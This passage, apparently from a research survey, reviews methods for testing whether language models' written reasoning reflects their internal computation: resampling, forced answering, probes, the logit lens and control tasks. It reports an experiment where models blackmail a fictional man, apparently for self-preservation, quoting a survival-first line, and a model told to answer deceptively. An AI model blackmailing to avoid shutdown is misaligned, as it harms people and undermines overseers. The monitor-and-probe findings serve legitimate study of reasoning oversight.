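Another solution is to let the model write the replacement. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, stop a trace just before a sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. They keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning, and compare their final answers with those of 100 continuations that keep the original sentence. The importance of a sentence *S* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

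importance(*S*) = KL( answers without *S* ‖ answers with *S* )

A sentence's importance is zero if the two distributions are the same. If 80% of continuations with the sentence and 30% of those without it reach one answer, and all the rest reach the same second answer, the importance is about 0.58.

Calculations had the largest effect under forced answering, but under resampling the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including decisions to go back. One of the problems asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Suppose the model then decides to check by converting the number to decimal. If the experimenters force an answer right after that sentence, the model will probably still give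 20, and the decision will seem to have had no effect. But if they let the model continue, the check may lead it to 19.

The difference matters for claims that a step is idle, because a step can determine the answer through what the model writes next. Bogdan and colleagues' evidence is limited, since it comes mainly from 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems. They chose these problems because the model solved them only some of the time.

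When an idea is removed from a trace, the model often writes it again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues extended the method to account for this by resampling until the idea stayed out and counting how many attempts this took. They applied it to a fictional scenario in which models blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect themselves.

The traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like confessions of motive. These were the easiest type of sentence to remove, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect.

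Here the trace contains a reason that seems to have had little effect, which is the opposite of the failure that hint tests are designed to detect. Macar and colleagues take the result as a challenge to the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail, but the experiment doesn't support going that far. They removed a sentence about survival, and a tendency to avoid shutdown could still affect the model's behavior through its internal states or its choice of plan.

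They also tested whether artificial edits give misleading results. At important points in the blackmail traces, and in traces from a similar scenario about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. These insertions barely changed how often the models went through with the blackmail or disclosure. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. In the blackmail traces, the models showed no immediate reaction to 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones.

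Earlier tests may therefore have underestimated how much models depend on their traces. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes generated by another model, and when answers rarely changed, part of the reason could be that the tested model didn't treat the inserted text as its own. Resampling has the opposite limitation, since it can only test sentences that the model sometimes writes. If a model never expresses doubt at some point in a trace, resampling can't show how doubt there would affect the answer.

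### Comparing the concepts behind the answer

All these tests examine only the network's inputs and outputs. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues had five models answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing a trace, and compared the models' internal states at the point where the answer appears. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature ideally represents a single concept.

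In the direct run, they then removed the features that were active in both runs and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would give a score of 0.6. The shared features matter to the answer, because removing them had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none, even when the two disturbances were equally strong.

The overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of this effect. Among examples with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A model can use many of the same concepts with and without a trace, and this overlap is weak evidence of whether those concepts produce the answer.

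The test shows less about the written trace than the paper suggests. The researchers removed the features mainly from a run in which the model wrote no trace. They got similar results in the run with a trace, but they didn't change what the trace said in either case. A large effect shows that the model relies on similar concepts with and without written reasoning, but not that the text reports them, and in case studies some influential concepts were missing from the text. One of the shared features in a question about Chinese folk art responded to Chinese-to-English translation. A reader who wants the reason for the answer would hardly need the trace to mention that, which supports Zaman and Srivastava's point that some omissions are harmless.

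### No record to check against

Faithfulness tests often disagree about the same models. Zaman and Srivastava found that Gemma-3-4B did relatively well on a test that replaces its traces with dots and relatively badly on one that makes it forget individual steps, while Llama-3.2-3B did well on the second test. Bogdan and colleagues estimated how sentences affect later ones in two ways, by resampling and by blocking the model's attention to a sentence, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.20. Part of the disagreement is noise, and the two methods also measure somewhat different kinds of influence.

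When two tests disagree, researchers can always say that the tests measure different things, because there is no independent record to check them against. Young makes this argument about the two classifiers and adds that neither can detect whether the model's internal process relied on the hint, because both take only the text as input. Probes trained to detect unfaithful traces don't solve the problem, because their training labels have to come from an existing test.

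Hint tests come closest to having a ground truth because the experimenters plant one of the causes. They know that the hint changed the answer, but not how it did so or what else contributed. Zaman and Srivastava consider two explanations for a trace that doesn't mention the hint. The model may have followed one line of reasoning that used the hint and left that part out, or it may have followed several at once and written down one that didn't use the hint. They say that distinguishing these explanations would require a controlled setting where the experimenters already knew which lines of reasoning were active.

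## Is the answer present inside before it is written?

Once a model has given its answer, researchers can go back through the trace, find when that answer first became readable from the internal states, and compare this with when the text revealed it. If the answer was readable from the internal states first, the text in between may read as deliberation over a question the model had already settled. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They mean that the model's text doesn't match its apparent internal state, not that the model is deceiving anyone.

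### Reading the same trace in different ways

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. For the first set, they kept 5,280 questions in 57 subjects from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. Most of these questions test recall. The second set, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 questions that tend to need several steps. At the same points in each trace, they compared an attention probe, forced answering and a monitor that read only the text.

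On held-out MMLU questions, the attention probe predicted R1's final answer 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions in the traces, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe on a single token. Boppana and colleagues think this is because the model updates its answer only at particular tokens. If five of the first 200 tokens carry the answer, a linear probe at token 200 probably misses all five, while an attention probe can learn to give them most of the weight. The researchers trained the attention probe on traces cut at random points so that it would work early in a trace as well as late.

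Reading a single token is less of a limitation when its position is fixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe that always reads the model's internal state at the colon ending "Let's think step by step:". The probe compares that state with the difference between the average state before a "yes" answer and the average state before a "no".

A probe that combines many tokens might compute part of the answer itself. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This is a weak test, because a probe trained on random labels would do badly on new questions however powerful it was. The probe may also be detecting the word that the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) discusses this objection.

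Forced answering gave similar results to the attention probe. On MMLU, both methods often identified the final answer from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could. In one example, R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe had more than 90% confidence in one option before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

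On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually for all three methods. At the start of R1's traces, the probe and forced answering were both wrong about 40% of the time. Two independent random guesses would both be wrong 56% of the time, so some information about the answer was probably already present. Boppana and colleagues had trained the probe only on MMLU, which could have lowered its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering showed the same gradual rise.

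### The performativity rate

To put a number on the mismatch, Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the probe and the monitor improve over a trace. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, take the slopes in bins that each cover 5% of the trace, and average the difference:

performativity rate = |Δprobe − Δmonitor|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over the whole trace, while the monitor's rises from 30% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.7, so the rate is 0.5. If both rose from 30% to 100%, the rate would be zero, meaning the answer became readable in the text as fast as it did in the model's internal states.

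| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is largely performative on the easier questions and genuine on the harder ones. The contrast is clear for R1, but GPT-OSS's rate of performative reasoning on the harder benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, is still about half its rate on MMLU, so "genuine" describes its traces there less well.

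The rate compares the slopes of the two accuracy curves and ignores the size of the gap between them. If the probe were right 90% of the time throughout and the monitor 30% of the time throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the probe identified the answer far more often than the monitor did from the text. The rate therefore has to be read alongside the accuracy curves. The gap also depends on the monitor's instructions. It was instructed not to guess too early, and a monitor instructed to guess more readily might have identified some answers sooner.

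### Second thoughts in the text

Reasoning traces often include moments when the model seems to change course, with phrases such as "Wait" or "I see now". If these moments were only for show, they should be just as common when the model's answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label these moments, then picked out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. They found 215 such traces among R1's 522 on MMLU and 124 among GPT-OSS's 514. The table shows the number of these moments per 100 steps.

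| Type | R1, confident traces | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, confident traces | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Second thoughts were roughly twice as common when the probe was less confident, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. The table doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe, since the confident traces still contained about half as many. Confident traces also tend to come from easier questions, which give a model less to reconsider, so the comparison is better evidence about questions than about individual moments.

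Boppana and colleagues therefore also looked at timing. They defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and looked for reconsiderations in the ten steps that followed. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond, this pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. The results also changed substantially with the size of the shift and the length of the window. So a "Wait" in the text is some evidence that the question was difficult for the model, but poor evidence that the model's internal answer changed at that moment.

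### Stopping when the answer is readable

If the rest of a trace changes nothing, the model could stop early. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending each trace once the probe reached a set level of confidence and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. Their published figures are easy to confuse. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, without thresholds. The body of the paper reports that R1 saved 68% on MMLU at 95% confidence and 50% on GPQA-Diamond at 80% confidence, and kept 97% of its accuracy in both cases. A summary that Boppana and colleagues published on the website of Goodfire, the company where most of them work, uses 95% confidence throughout:

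| Questions | R1, tokens saved | GPT-OSS, tokens saved | R1, share of accuracy kept | GPT-OSS, share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% | 100.8% | 98.2% |

The small losses on MMLU suggest that the later text sometimes matters. In one trace, R1 had to predict the output of a print statement in Python 3. After it had considered each option, the probe was 90% confident in the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. If the model had been stopped when the probe reached 90% confidence, it would have given the wrong answer. Boppana and colleagues accept that, if only accuracy matters, a model may have good reason to continue while it is confident. Some text that looks performative could therefore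 be a check that usually finds no error.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, decided when to stop by using probes that predict whether an intermediate answer is correct, rather than which answer the model will give. They split traces from six reasoning models at expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively", into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark each answer right or wrong. The probes were small classifiers trained on the last-layer state at the final token of each chunk. On competition mathematics, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.84. Probes transferred well between two of the mathematics sets, but one trained on grade-school mathematics scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

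When the distilled Llama model stopped at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct, it used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 90%, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's states contain information about correctness that the model does not use efficiently.

By the end of a chunk, the intermediate answer is already in the text, so these results don't show that it was present earlier. To test whether it was, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on states from earlier in the chunk to predict whether the answer would be correct. Its accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14% lower a tenth of the way through. They take this as a sign that the states contain information about the coming answer. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were correct, so always guessing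 "correct" would have nearly matched the probe's best accuracy. The training gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which can lower raw accuracy, so the probe may still have found a signal. That signal could be the problem's difficulty, though, since a model tends to get easy problems right whether or not it has the answer yet.

### Following commitment step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared internal states and text at every step, using nine open models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed when that probability exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement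 ranged from 4.4% to 91.6% across combinations of model and problem set.

The lens may detect the answer before it appears in the text, or may give it a low probability even though the text already contains it. For example, a trace that lists the options in a multiple-choice question could contain the correct one long before the model chooses it.

Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0%, was what they call confabulated steps, where the two measures disagree and the probability of the answer barely changes. They interpret these steps as text the model wrote after settling on an answer. A sample of 1,704 such steps supports this interpretation, since the committed answer never changed and its average probability was 0.85. Yet the full set contains more than 100,000 such steps, and an estimated 85.4% came from traces in which the internal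 answer did not lead the text by two or more steps. The definition also doesn't require a high probability, so a step qualifies if the text has already given the answer and the lens reading stays low.

The logit lens also has limits. In one mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-14B wrote a line of algebra ending in "= 16", the correct answer, while the lens gave that answer a probability of 0.00. In the next step, the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability rose to 1.00. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, at least in mathematical derivations, the lens may measure commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

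Their results on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, are also hard to interpret. In one trace, the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, and the model then wrote more than 30 further steps. But models got almost none of these problems right without a trace and more than 94% with one. Either most of the trace's benefit comes from writing the first step, or a high reading doesn't mean that the model could already give the answer.

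### Harder problems and other languages

Difficulty affects the gap in free-form mathematics too. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on grade-school problems (MGSM) and on problems from AIME, a much harder competition, in 11 languages. They kept a fraction *r* of each trace and forced the model to give a number. Their latent reasoning score counts correct answers that the model could not have copied from its own text:

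score = ∫₀¹ *a*(*r*) (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*

Here *a* is accuracy at each cut, and *g* is the share of the correct answers at that cut that already appear in the kept part of the trace. If a model gets 60% of problems right at one cut, and a quarter of those correct answers already appear in the kept text, that cut contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45 to the average.

| Model size | English, MGSM | Swahili, MGSM | English, AIME | Swahili, AIME |
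|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 14 billion | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 32 billion | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models often have the answer to an easy problem before they write it, but seldom do for a hard one. The score exaggerates the contrast because it counts only correct answers, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer gets no credit. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the English AIME problems, averaged over all the cuts, was 0.10, so its score could not have been higher than that. Boppana and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting the answer the model will give, right or wrong.

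A low score can also mean that the model writes its answer early. Nemotron-32B is a reasoning model built on the same base model as the 32-billion-parameter one in the table. It scored only 0.11 on English MGSM, although it was more accurate at most cuts. It often wrote the correct answer in the first 20% of its trace and spent the rest checking it. A monitor could read the answer in such a trace, though the trace may be longer than necessary.

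Some of the early answers may come from memory. Liu and colleagues took grade-school problems that a model could solve without a trace and changed one number in each. Without a trace, the models still gave the old answer within ten attempts for around 30% of the English problems. About a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, so the true share is somewhat lower. Rewording the problems without changing the numbers reduced accuracy less, and the largest model still solved 81% of the English ones. Most of the early answers therefore seem to involve some computation. A remembered answer is still present before it is written, but it is weaker evidence that the model reasoned internally.

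Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to test whether models process problems differently in each language. Within each model, the correct answer rose in rank at similar layers in all 11 languages. For widely used languages such as German, the internal states also resembled those for English, even on problems that the model got wrong. The researchers suggest that the models reason along a shared path centred on English, which would help explain why answers form later in Swahili.

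Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with difficulty. They cut traces at confabulated steps, made the model answer from there, and compared its accuracy with that from cuts one or two steps away. Accuracy was 8.0 percentage points higher at the confabulated steps on logical deduction puzzles and 4.5 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but no different on competition mathematics or GPQA-Diamond. Part of the advantage arises because they chose the step where the correct answer had its highest probability under the lens.

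### Larger models

If difficulty matters, the same question should produce a smaller gap between probe and monitor in a weaker model. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU with smaller models distilled from R1. The smaller models did have a smaller gap, especially early in the trace. Average probe accuracy rose from 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88.0% for R1. The probe for the smallest model started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace.

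The trend is uneven, since the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results at the start of their traces. R1 differs from the others in base model and training as well as size. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found no consistent effect of size when they forced answers after every sentence from Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues' scores on grade-school problems did rise steadily with size, so larger models probably do have more easy answers ready in advance. How much this widens the gap depends on how soon the model writes those answers down.

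### What multiple choice adds

Boppana and colleagues' main results all come from four-option questions, which may make early answers look more common than they are. A probe only has to distinguish four letters, and a model can favour an option without being able to produce the answer if it weren't given the options. A random first guess would also match the final answer a quarter of the time.

Datta and colleagues compared several task formats. On multiple-choice questions, between 50% and 68% of answers, depending on the model, never changed from the answer the model would have given without reasoning. The share was 8% to 31% on mathematics problems with numerical answers, and 87% to 99% when a model had to choose one tool from a list. The formats used different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the contrast.

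*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which Qwen3-32B answered the same mathematics questions either by choosing from options or by producing the value itself. With thinking turned off, the model sometimes gave an answer with no working when it could see the options. When it had to produce the value, it always wrote out some working, even though it was supposed to answer directly, and its accuracy fell to 52.6%. This suggests that seeing the options had made the working easier to skip.

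Other studies without answer options also find that answers develop during the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models rarely had the answer to grade-school problems early on and approached it step by step. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) finds that, for nearly all the models tested, the probability of the final answer rose as the model was given more of its own trace. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models used what they had written. But an average probability can rise even if many individual answers were fixed from the start, so this result doesn't rule out performative reasoning on some questions.

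An answer that changes during a trace may still settle well before the end. On three sets of harder problems, including GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, Datta and colleagues found that models wrote about 32% to 67% of their reasoning tokens after the forced answer last changed. But they could identify the last change only from the complete trace. On the ordinary mathematics problems, the forced answer changed 7 to 14 times on average, so an answer that looked settled halfway through could easily change again.

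## Does a readable answer show a decision?

A probe may predict a model's final answer early in a trace even if the model has not yet decided on it. The probe may have learned the task from its training examples, or it may detect something that tends to accompany the answer, such as the word the model is about to write. Even if the answer is in the internal states, the model may not be using it. Stopping a trace early needs only a correct prediction, but Boppana and colleagues' description of some traces as performative depends on the probe detecting something like a belief.

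### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Researchers raised these doubts about grammar probes before reasoning models existed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "ran" might always count as a plural noun, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo's states can't encode made-up tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

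| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real tags, but the neural network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. This control works because the same words appear again in the test, unlike the exam questions in Boppana and colleagues' check with random labels.

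*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe can read from its states. The researchers trained a linear probe on the states of BERT, another early model, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probe's accuracy was within about a percentage point of always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

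| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes easily detected the start of a phrase, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal (0.085), although six is a small sample.

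In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.2. So the same information can matter in one task and not in another. Barez and colleagues note in their survey that unchanged performance doesn't prove the information was unused, since the model may have another route to its output. The same is true when steps are deleted from a trace.

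### The final answer or the next name

When a model weighs several candidate answers in a written trace, it has to name them, and just before each name its state must contain the information needed to write it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon tested whether answer probes might be picking up this information. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, synthetic puzzles with several possible answers and asked it to write out its reasoning. In 353 correctly solved puzzles, the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. The researchers trained two probes of the same kind on the model's state at the token just before that wrong name, one to predict the upcoming name and the other to predict the final answer.

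The two probes need different chance levels. With five candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right one time in five. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had merely learned to rule out the right answer would be correct one time in four. Averaged over the actual puzzles, which had varying numbers of candidates, the chance levels were 0.186 and 0.234. The emission gap compares how far each probe rises above its own level:

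next name: 0.966 − 0.234 = 0.732

final answer: 0.221 − 0.186 = 0.035

emission gap: 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

The published figure is 0.696, which differs from the value calculated above because the inputs there are rounded. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.575 on the same kind of puzzle. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next name became readable around layer 20 of 32, while the final answer stayed near chance in every layer tested. The result therefore doesn't come only from the last layer, where the state has to predict the next token.

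The answer probe scored near chance at these positions, as it should if the model had not yet worked out the answer. A probe at the end of the prompt also scored near chance. The probe's accuracy can mislead when the next name is the final answer. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote its answer in the conclusion, the answer probe was right 18.2% of the time. This rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. Measuring only at the peak would suggest a clearly readable answer, though much of the signal seems to appear and fade as the model writes the word. The drop doesn't mean that the model had abandoned its answer, since later tokens can retrieve it from the text through attention.

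### A case where the order reverses

Han and colleagues then tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using an attention probe over the whole trace so far, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They looked at every position where the next option letter within 64 tokens differed from the final answer. On 467 new questions, the probe for the next letter beat a constant guess by 23.0 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 62.8. The difference was −39.8 points, the opposite of the result on the puzzles.

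The probe for the final answer already scored 40.2 points above the constant guess before any answer letter had appeared in the trace, so it wasn't just copying letters. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it tracked the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. These results support Boppana and colleagues' finding that answers can be read early.

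The sizes of the two results can't be compared directly because the model, task, prompt, positions and probe all changed. The next mention was also one token away on the puzzles but up to 64 tokens away on MMLU. In addition, the final answer stays the same throughout a trace, while the next letter keeps changing. Guessing the best single letter for each question would be right only 57.7% of the time for the next letter, but always right for the final answer. A probe can therefore do well on the final answer by recognising the question, without following the trace.

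Han and colleagues tried both tasks on both models with the same type of probe to find out what reversed the order. The comparison failed on the puzzles because the probes for the next name didn't train properly. On MMLU, an exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 35.6 points at layer 19. The same model had favoured the next name on the puzzles, so the reversal doesn't seem to require a different model. The order may reverse because answers form early on MMLU, as in Boppana and colleagues' tests, whereas the puzzles require steps that the model has to write out.

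### When a probe finds nothing

A low score is hard to interpret, as the failed comparison shows. For Qwen3.5-4B on the puzzles, only 2 of 12 probes for the next name improved on their training data. Han and colleagues reported no accuracy for these probes and drew no conclusion about the model. Concluding that the information was missing would have contradicted their earlier result, in which a simpler probe read the next name from the same model with 96.6% accuracy. However, that result was obtained with thinking mode off and only at the token just before the name.

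A probe that trains normally can still fail to detect the signal it is supposed to find. Han and colleagues tested for this with planted signals. They added the vector for the correct candidate to each state at three strengths, retrained the answer probe, and checked whether it could recover the planted answer.

| Strength of planted signal | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| Full | 97.5% |
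| One tenth | 31.7% |
| About one thirtieth | 24.9% |
| None | 22.1% |

The probe could therefore detect a weak signal of this kind, and any natural signal in the same form must have been weaker still. But the model could encode its answer in another direction, which this check would miss.

Planted signals were also useful in an experiment that tested whether the model's answers to MMLU questions were readable at the end of the prompt. The first probe represented each option by its text. It couldn't recover planted answers because the options were too similar in meaning, so Han and colleagues discarded the result. They then gave each option position a fixed code. The new probe recovered 88.2% of answers planted at one-tenth strength, but identified the model's natural answer only 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This null result is more informative than the discarded one because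 the new probe could detect planted answers, but it covers only one position and layer under one prompt.

High scores also need a check. In a label shuffle, researchers scramble the labels before training, which should reduce the probe's accuracy to chance. It did on the puzzles, but on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a probe trained on shuffled labels still predicted the next option letter 42.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters are more likely to come next whatever the state contains. The probe trained on unshuffled labels scored 79.4%, but Han and colleagues had decided in advance to disqualify any setting that failed the shuffle, so they left this one out of their main evidence.

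### Scores that mix the target with something else

A probe can rank every example correctly and still measure more than its target. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains this with two yes-or-no properties: the target *T*, and a nuisance *N* that tends to occur with it. Suppose *T* is 1 when a restaurant review praises the service, *N* is 1 when it praises the food, and a probe's score is *T* + 0.5*N*:

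| | Good food | Bad food |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Bad service | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Every review that praises the service scores higher than every review that criticises it, so the AUROC is 1, as it would be for a score that measures service alone. But a change in the food moves the score half as much as a change in the service.

Klein trained many simple probes on the states of two models, using reviews in which opinions of the food and service agreed 90% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best in accuracy. When only the opinion of the food changed, their service scores moved by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. This test used fewer than 90 edited reviews that passed the quality checks. A larger test used more than 1,400 edited biographies of surgeons and nurses. Among equally accurate probes, changing the person's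 gender moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the distance between the two jobs.

Most of this sensitivity seems to come from the training examples. In ordinary Amazon reviews, people refer to themselves about equally often whether or not they liked the product. When Klein selected training reviews in which self-reference went with negative opinions, the probes for negative sentiment learned to respond to self-reference. The systematic effect mostly disappeared when the two were no longer correlated in the training examples. An answer probe trained at positions where the model is about to write its answer has the same problem, because the decision and the next word nearly always agree there. Klein studied reviews and biographies, so the size of the effect in reasoning traces is unknown.

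Klein reduced this problem by choosing the probe that did best on examples where the target and nuisance disagreed, rather than the one with the best overall accuracy. On the restaurant reviews, this lowered Qwen's average sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54. Adding candidate probes with the nuisance directions removed lowered the sensitivity to 0.34, with an average loss in AUROC of under 0.01. But a researcher who doesn't suspect that a probe responds to the next word, for example, won't collect examples that could reveal it.

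### From reading to use

Even a probe that measures only its target may read information that the model doesn't use. Han and colleagues tried to test whether the model used this information in their puzzles by steering its states at layer 20 towards a different candidate. To check whether steering could change an answer at all, they first applied it at the point where the model writes its answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no causal conclusion. Without this check, they might have taken the lack of effect elsewhere as evidence that the model ignores what the probe reads.

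In an exploratory follow-up test, they took the whole layer-20 state from just before the model named one candidate and put it just before the model named another. The model then wrote the transplanted candidate's name 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the state came from a random position in the same trace. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, barely more than the 0.3% without a swap.

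These results don't prove that naming a candidate and choosing an answer are separate processes. The first result is close to inevitable, because a full state from just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write that name. A model that names the wrong candidate in the middle of a trace can also still solve the puzzle. Han and colleagues don't claim that the final answer is insensitive to the swap, because they had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect.

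Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a successful intervention in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's state into features, then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

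Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer in 13% of cases with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped it in 6% of cases, and removing random features flipped it in 1%. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the features were chosen on half the data and tested on the other half. Shared features then flipped the answer in 12.2% of cases and probe-only features in 8.5%.

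The title overstates what the experiment found. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so what the probe read did affect the model's behaviour. The attempt to pick out the important features failed when it used only the probe's weights, which ignore how active each feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 features were enough to flip 17.6% of answers. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment shows that the direction influences which word the model says, but not that it represents the model's belief about the facts.

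### Probes for unfaithful traces

If written traces can mislead, a probe that detects misleading traces from internal states would be very useful, but its training labels usually come from tests on the model's input and output text.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) describes probes trained on three small open models to detect what the authors call motivated reasoning. They labelled a response as motivated if the model switched to a hinted answer, and used a keyword filter to exclude traces that mentioned the hint. The probes predicted motivated responses with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 before the model had written anything. At the end of the trace, they outperformed GPT-5 nano, which read the whole text. Mirtaheri and Belkin conclude that internal states reveal motivated reasoning more reliably than monitoring does.

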